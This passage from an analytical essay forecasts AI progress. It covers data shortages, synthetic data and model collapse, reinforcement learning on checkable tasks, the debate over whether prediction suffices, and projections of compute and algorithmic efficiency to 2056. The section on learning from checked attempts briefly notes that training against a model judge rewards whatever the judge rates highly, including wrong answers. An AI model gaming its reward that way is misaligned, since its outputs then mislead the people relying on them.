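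Later work has added to these gains but also shown that some of them overlap. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) used an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens to match the result of training on a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in the input during part of the training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. They also tested a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of predicting from left to right. Earlier studies had found that this design learned more from scarce data. With the usual weight decay, Xu's group also found an advantage, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With strong weight decay on both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

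All of these experiments used small datasets. The largest that Kim's group used to train models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier run. The fitted curves suggest the saving holds as datasets grow, but no public experiment has tested this at trillions of tokens. If a fivefold saving held at that scale, developers could use 25 times more compute before running short of data, which is two more years of compute growth at the present rate.

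### Text written by models

Models already produce text on the scale of the web. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's systems alone were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day could write twice that, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Training on such text can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the text becomes more and more uniform and unrealistic, an effect known as model collapse. One cause is that a finite sample can miss rare words. Suppose that one word in a thousand in the original text is "savanna", and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 words. The chance that "savanna" never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a new model trained only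 on those 1,000 words can't learn that the word exists, and neither can any of its successors.

But developers can keep the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that generated data can sometimes help when mixed with real data, though Kim and colleagues object that the comparison held neither compute nor data equal. In a more convincing experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million real tokens, had it generate text freely, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model clearly outperformed the first and matched the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single, well-tuned model of any size.

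Collapse is therefore a risk when generated data replaces real data, and developers can avoid it. But the generated text contained no facts missing from the original 200 million tokens. It helped the second model learn more from them, much as an ensemble does. Rephrased data, where a model rewrites web pages in other styles, probably has the same limit. Training on it can work better than repeating the original text, but a rewritten page about antelopes contains no new observations of them.

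### Private data, images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding this text to the training data would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The real gain would be smaller because the text is lower quality, rival companies each own part of it, and people didn't expect their private messages to be used for training.

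Estimates for images and video depend on how one converts a picture into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and conclude that this is not enough to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a higher estimate, in which such data could increase the public stock tenfold or more. Even that would delay the bottleneck by less than three years, and only if a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text. Self-supervised learning has had mixed results in vision, so there is little reason to assume this.

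Data from sensors and scientific instruments has no comparable limit. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that genome sequencing would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But nobody has shown that training on genomes makes a model better at law or history. Some mixtures of data, such as text and images, do help, but researchers would need scaling laws for this kind of transfer to know how much it can help.

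### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also trains a model on its own output, but the checker adds information the model did not have. This training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in attempts that pass the check, while pretraining teaches it to imitate its training text, including the mistakes.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20 tries. In 64 tries, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of succeeding at least once. The developer then has a correct solution that no person wrote and that the model would rarely produce in a single try. Training on many such solutions raises the model's success rate, so it can begin to solve harder problems.

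This method needs very little human data. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and led to trillions of generated tokens. The generated tokens are not equivalent to trillions of tokens of new text, because each attempt is only marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information however long the attempt is. But the method does turn compute, which is the resource that is growing, into useful training data.

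The approach suits mathematics and code because a proof checker or a set of tests can reliably check an answer in seconds. The rules of a game also determine who won, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself. A legal strategy or a history essay has no such test. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then the training rewards whatever the judge rates highly, including wrong answers. Finding out whether a new drug or a business plan works may take years. The method also fails on problems that the model never solves. If the success rate is one in a million, 64 attempts will almost always yield nothing to learn from. The method's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it can relieve a data shortage in fields where answers are hard to check.

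### What the limit means for 2030 and 2050

Running short of text by 2030 would probably slow pretraining without stopping it. In Hoffmann's formula, the penalty for limited data at 300 trillion tokens is about 0.01 with the corrected constants and 0.04 with the original ones, so unlimited text could not lower the loss by more than that. These figures may understate the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for scarce data grows with the size of the model, which Hoffmann's formula leaves out, and a small drop in loss may make a large difference to what a model can do.

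Nesov's projection of how a slowdown might look assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. The ideal training run for 2031 would need 15 times as many, so developers make the model about four times larger than ideal and train it on the same data about four times. On a rough estimate, the advance from 2028 to 2031 would then be about two-thirds as large as the one from 2026 to 2028, despite taking a year longer. Slower growth in compute is also part of the reason. Epoch AI expects enough data to keep compute growing to 2030 if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful. Synthetic data seems likely to be useful for mathematics and code, where the evidence is already good.

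Pretraining on human text can't drive progress through the 2030s and 2040s if methods still need as much data as today's. If public text keeps growing by 3% a year, the stock will about double by 2050, which is enough for ten months of growth in compute at today's pace. At 10% a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues consider, the stock would grow tenfold, which is enough for less than three years.

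Systems could keep improving despite a shortage of data. People learn from far less text than these systems do, so researchers may find ways to reduce the data needed much further, and they have more than two decades to look. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a system's own actions, in simulations and in the real world, may let developers overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. If this approach works only where a computer can check the result, the systems of 2050 could be far better than people at mathematics and programming while improving much more slowly at work that depends on human judgment.

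## Is learning to predict data enough, or is something else needed?

Even with unlimited data, today's way of training language models may lack something essential. Several people who built modern AI think so, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun believes it is an abstract model of the physical world. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, believe it is learning from experience. Other critics point out that models generalize poorly from a few examples.

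### Predicting summaries instead of details

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs. He still favors self-supervised learning but objects to training a system to predict every detail of its input. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he gives the example of a gas. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but the ideal gas law predicts the pressure well because it ignores individual molecules. LeCun wants machines to find such simplifications themselves and use them in a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action.

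His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The version in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, learns from recordings in these steps:

1. An encoder, E, turns the current observation, o₁, into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it.
2. A predictor, P, takes this embedding and the action, a, and predicts the embedding of the next observation.
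3. The encoder turns the next observation in the recording, o₂, into an embedding too.
4. Training adjusts both networks to bring the two embeddings closer together.

The quantity to minimize, averaged over the recordings, is

loss = ‖P(E(o₁), a) − E(o₂)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. With this term alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving the same output for everything, which would be useless. The second term, R(E), prevents this "collapse" by penalizing embeddings that are too alike, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

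To plan, the system feeds each predicted embedding back into the predictor to simulate several steps ahead. It then searches for the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of its goal, such as a picture of a cup on a shelf.

Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, which first learned from internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects without any training there. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). A task with ten actions would still take almost three minutes to plan. *World Models* (2026) reports that, on kitchen videos, the model scored 39.7% for including the right next action among its five best guesses. These results show that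 the method works, but they are far from general physical skill.

In July 2026 LeCun repeated one of his favorite arguments, that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the largest chatbot (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In earlier lectures he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child takes in 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 waking hours, about twice the size of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. But V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as the child has been awake, and it can do far less than the child. The amount of sensory data therefore can't fully explain why the child is more capable.

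### Learning from experience

Children also act on the world and see what happens. Silver, who helped create DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton want machines to learn mainly this way. In a 2025 paper on an "Era of Experience", they predict that the data that agents gather for themselves will eventually far outpace human data, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. The agents would keep adapting for months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

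Silver and Sutton object to human data mainly because a machine that imitates people also copies their errors. A machine trained only on writing from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events as the work of spirits, and it would have to experiment to find a better theory.

Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating.

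Leading developers have already adopted part of this program by training reasoning models on their own checked attempts. Researchers still disagree about whether human text is a good starting point and whether models should keep learning after release. The best evidence for Silver's side is AlphaZero, which learned without human games. However, AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each board game it played, and Sutton and Javed themselves say the real world cannot be simulated perfectly.

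### Weak generalization

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 podcast interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform AI by itself. His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice. A more talented student who practices for 100 hours does nearly as well and has the better career.

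In 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, turned a similar idea into a test called ARC. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Between 2020 and early 2024, the scores of OpenAI's general language models rose only from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet acknowledged that this was a real advance. His team has since made harder versions, including small games whose rules the player must discover.

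Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on less similar ones. In 2018 he listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, has difficulty telling causes from correlations, and has trouble drawing conclusions that a text does not state. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

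### The case that current methods are enough

Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still expect language models to go much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". OpenAI's Pachocki expects lower pretraining loss to keep bringing new abilities.

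They argue that predicting well enough requires understanding. In 2023, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that ends with "The murderer is", followed by a name. Style and grammar don't identify the murderer, so a model must use the clues to give the right name a high probability. Learning to predict text also need not limit a model to the level of the average writer, because a text may record the result of an experiment or calculation that its author could not have predicted.

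Supporters also doubt that a breakthrough is necessary. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year over the past decade, and Genewein and colleagues attribute this largely to many small changes rather than a few inventions like the transformer. Ten more years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 59,000. Together, such small improvements might achieve what critics think only a new method can.

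Past claims about the limits of AI also give reason for doubt. According to Erdil, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could do only what a programmer could specify as a set of procedures. Networks that learned their own procedures soon proved this wrong. Economists then described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before it began to write programs and draw pictures.

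This record shows that critics often pick the wrong limits, but it doesn't rule out a limit. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach could equally well reach its natural limits by 2030.

### Which gaps have closed?

Some predictions by leading critics failed quickly. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table moves the objects on it. By the end of that year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. Models can now also draw many of the unstated conclusions on Marcus's list.

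Reasoning models can write answers of 10,000 tokens and still be right, because they correct some of their mistakes. In 2023 LeCun argued that long answers must fail because errors add up, but his formula doesn't allow for these corrections. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, the formula gives an answer of n tokens a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ of staying correct. For e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is only about 0.005%.

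LeCun still holds his main position, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he repeated it in March 2026, while conceding that the models were becoming very good at writing code. In October 2025 he had predicted that existing language models would be obsolete within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LLMs Will Be Obsolete Within 5 Years*. That prediction may be hard to judge in 2030, because LeCun does not count models that search through many candidate answers as pure language models. If a system containing a language model succeeds, both sides could cite it as evidence.

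Models are still worse than people at learning from few examples, though the gap has narrowed. They can now pick up many new rules from a few examples in their input, as the ARC scores show. But a child encounters perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and large models train on at least 100,000 times as many. The methods that reduce the data needed by a factor of five or ten would still leave models training on at least 10,000 times as many words as a child encounters.

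Continual learning, which means learning new things after release without losing old ones, remains largely unsolved. Developers usually release a model with fixed weights. It can keep notes and reread them, but this doesn't change its weights. Further training on new material changes the weights that store old skills, so the model can lose those skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 study, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image tasks, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. They prevented such losses by continually resetting a few little-used units, a method called continual backpropagation. Sutton now says the ideas behind this method make forgetting "totally curable", but no one has shown this in a frontier language model.

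Physical skill is the clearest remaining gap. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that in October 2026 LeCun repeated his comparison with learner drivers and pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared for. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 64.9% for controlling simulated robots shows rapid progress, though simulators leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle. In a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI (2025)) held that reading text or watching video cannot teach an agent how to act, but it saw no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level skill. V-JEPA 2 suggests that an agent may need surprisingly little practice once it has watched enough video.

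AI models can go beyond their training examples. They have solved problems that no one had solved before, so they can't have copied the answers. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, among other results. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month. But models are still unreliable. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the best published score is only 41.3%. Mathematicians can tolerate unreliability because they can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a robot surgeon has to succeed almost every time.

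### How much does each stage of training contribute?

Recent progress would support the view that prediction is enough if it came mostly from pretraining, and Silver and Sutton's case if it came mostly from reinforcement learning. Developers don't publish how much each contributed, but Ho and colleagues' capability scores allow a rough estimate.

The scores rose by 1.05 points between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run than GPT-5 but no reasoning training, scored 2.09. If GPT-5's base model was about as good as GPT-4.5's, better base models account for 0.49 of the 1.05 points, or 47%. If it was only as good as the base model of GPT-4o, which scored 1.77, their share falls to 16%. Reasoning training and extra computation at answer time would account for the rest of the gain, between 53% and 84%.

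A 2025 experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek helps to separate these two. Reinforcement learning raised one base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it further, to 86.7%. About 78% of the total gain thus came with reinforcement learning and 22% from extra attempts. Applying this ratio to the whole period gives the following division:

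| Source of improvement, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Rough share |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15–45% |
| Reinforcement learning | 40–65% |
| Extra computation at answer time | 10–20% |

The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The ratio comes from one mathematics test of one model, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also had ordinary post-training, which the estimate counts as pretraining. DeepSeek's model also learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, so some of that gain came from using more computation per answer. The stages also depend on each other, since reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that the base model never produces. Pretraining's share has probably grown since early 2026, because OpenAI's base models have improved much faster.

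### What researchers believe

The AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the participants were academics and just over half were from North America, according to The Decoder. Participants could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other physical agents, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 answers. The survey also predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

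In October 2026 the technology outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says that 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The drop from 76% in the earlier survey to 52% in this one doesn't show that opinion has changed, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

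Some researchers who believe that a breakthrough is needed don't expect a long wait. In the Cybernews survey, 68 of the 103 researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 must have held both views.

Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus a broader question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In late 2025, the 274 participants put the chance at 95%. This doesn't contradict the AAAI result, because LeCun's world models and Sutton's continually learning agents also use neural networks. AGI could require a new approach and still be based on deep learning.

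### Why this matters more over 30 years than over three

AI can improve a lot over three years without closing any of these gaps, because developers can still scale up known methods and build better training tasks. New ideas also take time to spread. The transformer was introduced in 2017 but reached the general public only in late 2022, with ChatGPT. LeCun says research can take five to 30 years to change an industry. The method that dominates in 2029 has therefore probably already been published, but by 2050 a method that doesn't exist yet may have replaced it.

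Deep learning has been dominant only since 2012, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last. If it has lasted T years and we know nothing else about its lifespan, the chance that it will last at least t more years is T/(T + t). Deep learning has been dominant for 14 years, so the rule gives it an 82% chance of staying dominant for another three years but only a 32% chance for another 30. We know much more about deep learning than the rule assumes, including how well it has worked so far, so these figures are probably too low.

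The extra decades also give researchers more time to find what is missing. Erdil estimates that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find the brain's learning algorithm and that developers had used up to 10³⁰ FLOP by early 2025. If the compute needed is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between these figures, a thousandfold increase would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude and have a 20% chance of being enough. Each further thousandfold increase would add another 20 percentage points.

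A forecast of capability could therefore be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates from the scaling of language models and predicts human-level AI in 2045. If those models stop improving in 2032 and a method with continual learning reaches human level in 2045, the date will be correct. But the scaling laws behind the forecast will have failed, and they will be of little use for predicting what the new systems can do next.

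## How much computing power could there be in 2036, 2046 and 2056?

Most long-range forecasts of AI start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a laboratory uses four times as much compute as it did a year ago, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth into three factors:

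1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11 times a year

They round this down to 10, which gives a factor of 10 billion over a decade. The same rate over 30 years would give a factor of 10³⁰. That can't happen, if only because spending can't outgrow the world economy for long, so forecasting 2056 requires estimating how long each source of growth can last.

### Hardware and spending

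The hardware factor is the yearly growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, measured as a chip's speed divided by its inflation-adjusted price. It is the steadiest of the three factors, at about 1.5× a year for six decades. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives 1.49× a year since 2023, although computing power per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

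The spending factor depends on whose spending one counts. The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending across the industry has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Each dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest data center companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or grown about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown in chip sales, but they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

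The computing power used in training runs grew faster than the industry's total computing capacity because developers gave runs a larger share of the available chips and let them last longer. Neither trend can continue for many years. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. If the computing power used per run grew fivefold a year and the world's capacity grew 2.3-fold, a single run would occupy all of that capacity in less than five years.

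Longer runs also stop paying off, because a laboratory that waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date, and the effective compute available per month grows tenfold a year. A run of L years uses the technology of its starting date, so what it achieves is proportional to

L × 10^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln 10, or about five months. Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman also consider three to six months reasonable. They expected training compute to grow only 2.5- to 3-fold a year without longer runs, but in 2025 they still thought the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade.

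### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware or spending. One approach is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

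The other approach fits an equation to many models at once. For Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose by 0.18 points whenever compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72), and by 0.30 points a year with compute held fixed. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

e^(0.30/0.18) ≈ 5

with a 95% range of 2 to 10. These numbers agree well with the wider trend. Fourfold growth in compute would add 0.18 × ln 4, or 0.25 points, and together with the 0.30 points from better methods this gives 0.55, the yearly gain of the best models. But the equation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

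The assumption that these factors are independent is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the networks that preceded them in language processing. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, or about 2.2 times a year, mostly from the transformer itself and Hoffmann's better balance of model size and data. This is a very long extrapolation, since none of the experiments went above 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it is right, part of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of a few old ideas as models get larger. Algorithmic progress would then slow whenever growth in compute did, and multiplying the factors as if they were independent would give too high a figure if compute grows slowly.

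Estimates of slow progress come from small models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter network to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2 times when better use of data is included. The contest leaves out methods that help only at large scale, and some of the winning tricks probably don't work on larger models.

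At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which copies much of the large model's ability with little compute. Doing so does not advance the frontier, so a 60-fold yearly gain is almost certainly too high for frontier progress.

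Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on software progress, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Six years at that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two networks have broadly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the difference. Developers now filter web pages, generate examples and pay for material aimed at the tasks they want models to do. These gains may not last as long as gains from better learning methods, because cleaning up a dataset can only help so much.

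### What falling prices add

Prices offer a check on these estimates because customers pay for results, not FLOP. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Genewein and colleagues, is 13-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall, a factor of 1.5 a year. The rest comes from smaller models, better software for running them and competition between sellers, so the fall in prices isn't a direct measure of progress in training.

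Hardware also improves in ways that counting arithmetic operations doesn't measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and software would cut the cost of running a fixed AI system at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. So the best systems of 2026 should be very cheap to run by 2036, even if newer systems are barely more capable. This assumes the continuation of a price trend that has been measured only since 2023.

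### How long can spending grow?

When Sevilla and Edelman made their forecast in 2025, Nvidia was taking in about $100 billion a year. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had taken in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centers. At that rate, its data center revenue is roughly $430 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at a little over 60%, so the world probably spends around $700 billion a year on AI chips.

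World output is about $120 trillion a year. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches a tenth of that after

ln(12 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 3.1 years

or around the start of 2030. At the slower rate of 1.7, it takes 5.4 years. The starting figure is rough, but doubling or halving it moves the first date by only nine months. A tenth of world output would be more than a third of everything the world now invests in buildings, roads, machines and the rest. If spending somehow kept growing 2.5-fold until 2056, it would be about two billion times the size of the economy.

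Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, outside investors or much higher revenue, and an investment bust could end that growth sooner.

### Three cases for physical compute

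The table shows how much computing power the AI industry could buy in a year, as a multiple of what it buys in 2026. In the "long build-out" scenario, spending rises tenfold by 2036, to about $7 trillion, or 4% of world output, and then grows with the economy at 3% a year. The "fading hardware" scenario assumes the same spending, but the yearly hardware gain drops from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2 in 2031 and to 1.05 in 2041.

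| Case | Spending | Hardware gains | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | Stays at the 2026 level | 1.5 a year throughout | 58 | 3,300 | 190,000 |
| Long build-out | Tenfold by 2036, then 3% a year | 1.5 a year throughout | 580 | 45,000 | 3.5 million |
| Fading hardware | Tenfold by 2036, then 3% a year | 1.5, then 1.2, then 1.05 | 190 | 810 | 1,800 |

The early plateau scenario has the least compute in 2036. By 2046 it has four times as much as the fading hardware scenario, and by 2056 about a hundred times as much, even though the industry is spending only an eighteenth as much. Investment matters most in forecasts for the next few years, but over 30 years, whether chips keep improving matters more.

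For a while, the largest training run could grow faster than the table shows by using a larger share of the industry's chips. If its share starts at 2.5%, this could multiply its computing power by at most 40, and only once. Faster economic growth would also help, and Sevilla and Edelman think AI could raise it to 10% a year by 2035. If growth then stayed at that rate, spending could rise 6.7-fold between 2036 and 2056 instead of 1.8-fold, which is still much less than the difference hardware makes.

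### Adding better algorithms

The slow assumption is that algorithms become 1.6 times as efficient each year, as in Gundlach's contest, and the fast one is that they become 3 times as efficient, as in Genewein's estimate. Neither rate can simply continue for 30 years. At the fast rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ over that time, and a developer could match Grok 4 with about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network of 140,000 parameters on fewer than 3 million tokens. A network that small could not store the facts stored in Grok 4.

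The next table therefore applies each rate in full only until 2036. After that, each decade adds half as many powers of ten as the one before. The slow assumption gives gains of 110, 1,200 and 3,700 times by 2036, 2046 and 2056, and the fast one gives 59,000, 14 million and 220 million times. Multiplying these gains by physical compute gives effective compute, again relative to 2026. The lower figure in each cell uses the slow assumption and the higher figure uses the fast one.

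| Case | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | 6 × 10³ to 3 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁸ to 4 × 10¹³ |
| Long build-out | 6 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ to 6 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹⁰ to 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fading hardware | 2 × 10⁴ to 1 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁵ to 1 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Today's rate extended | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

The highest figure for 2056 is about 100 million times the lowest. Algorithms account for a factor of 60,000 and hardware for a factor of about 2,000. The low figures may still be too high, since algorithms seem to improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

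At today's pace of tenfold a year, effective compute would reach the lowest figure for 2056 in less than seven years and the highest in about 15, instead of the 30 years assumed here. These figures don't show how much more capable the models would become. Automated research might also break the assumptions behind them by speeding up the search for better algorithms.

### Chips, construction and power

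Before 2030, the most likely physical constraints are in the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, while the supply of processors was sufficient. Manufacturers can expand both, and output is still rising quickly. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the total computing power shipped doubled.

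Larger investments in computing power take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a developer needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, and two to three years to build a very large one or its power plant. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between the plan and the finished product, so investors who want to see returns before they commit more money must wait longer. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035.

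Construction has since gone faster than forecast in this analysis. The analysis put the completion of Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by November 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lead times have probably not slowed the largest projects much yet, though few of those projects have needed new chip factories.

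Supplying AI with electricity is a local problem now and could become a global one in the 2030s. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. The world's average electricity supply is around 3,500 gigawatts, so 30 gigawatts for AI would be just under 1% of it. *AI in 2030* projected a share of 1.2% for 2030 in one passage and more than 2% in another, and 1.2% now looks too low.

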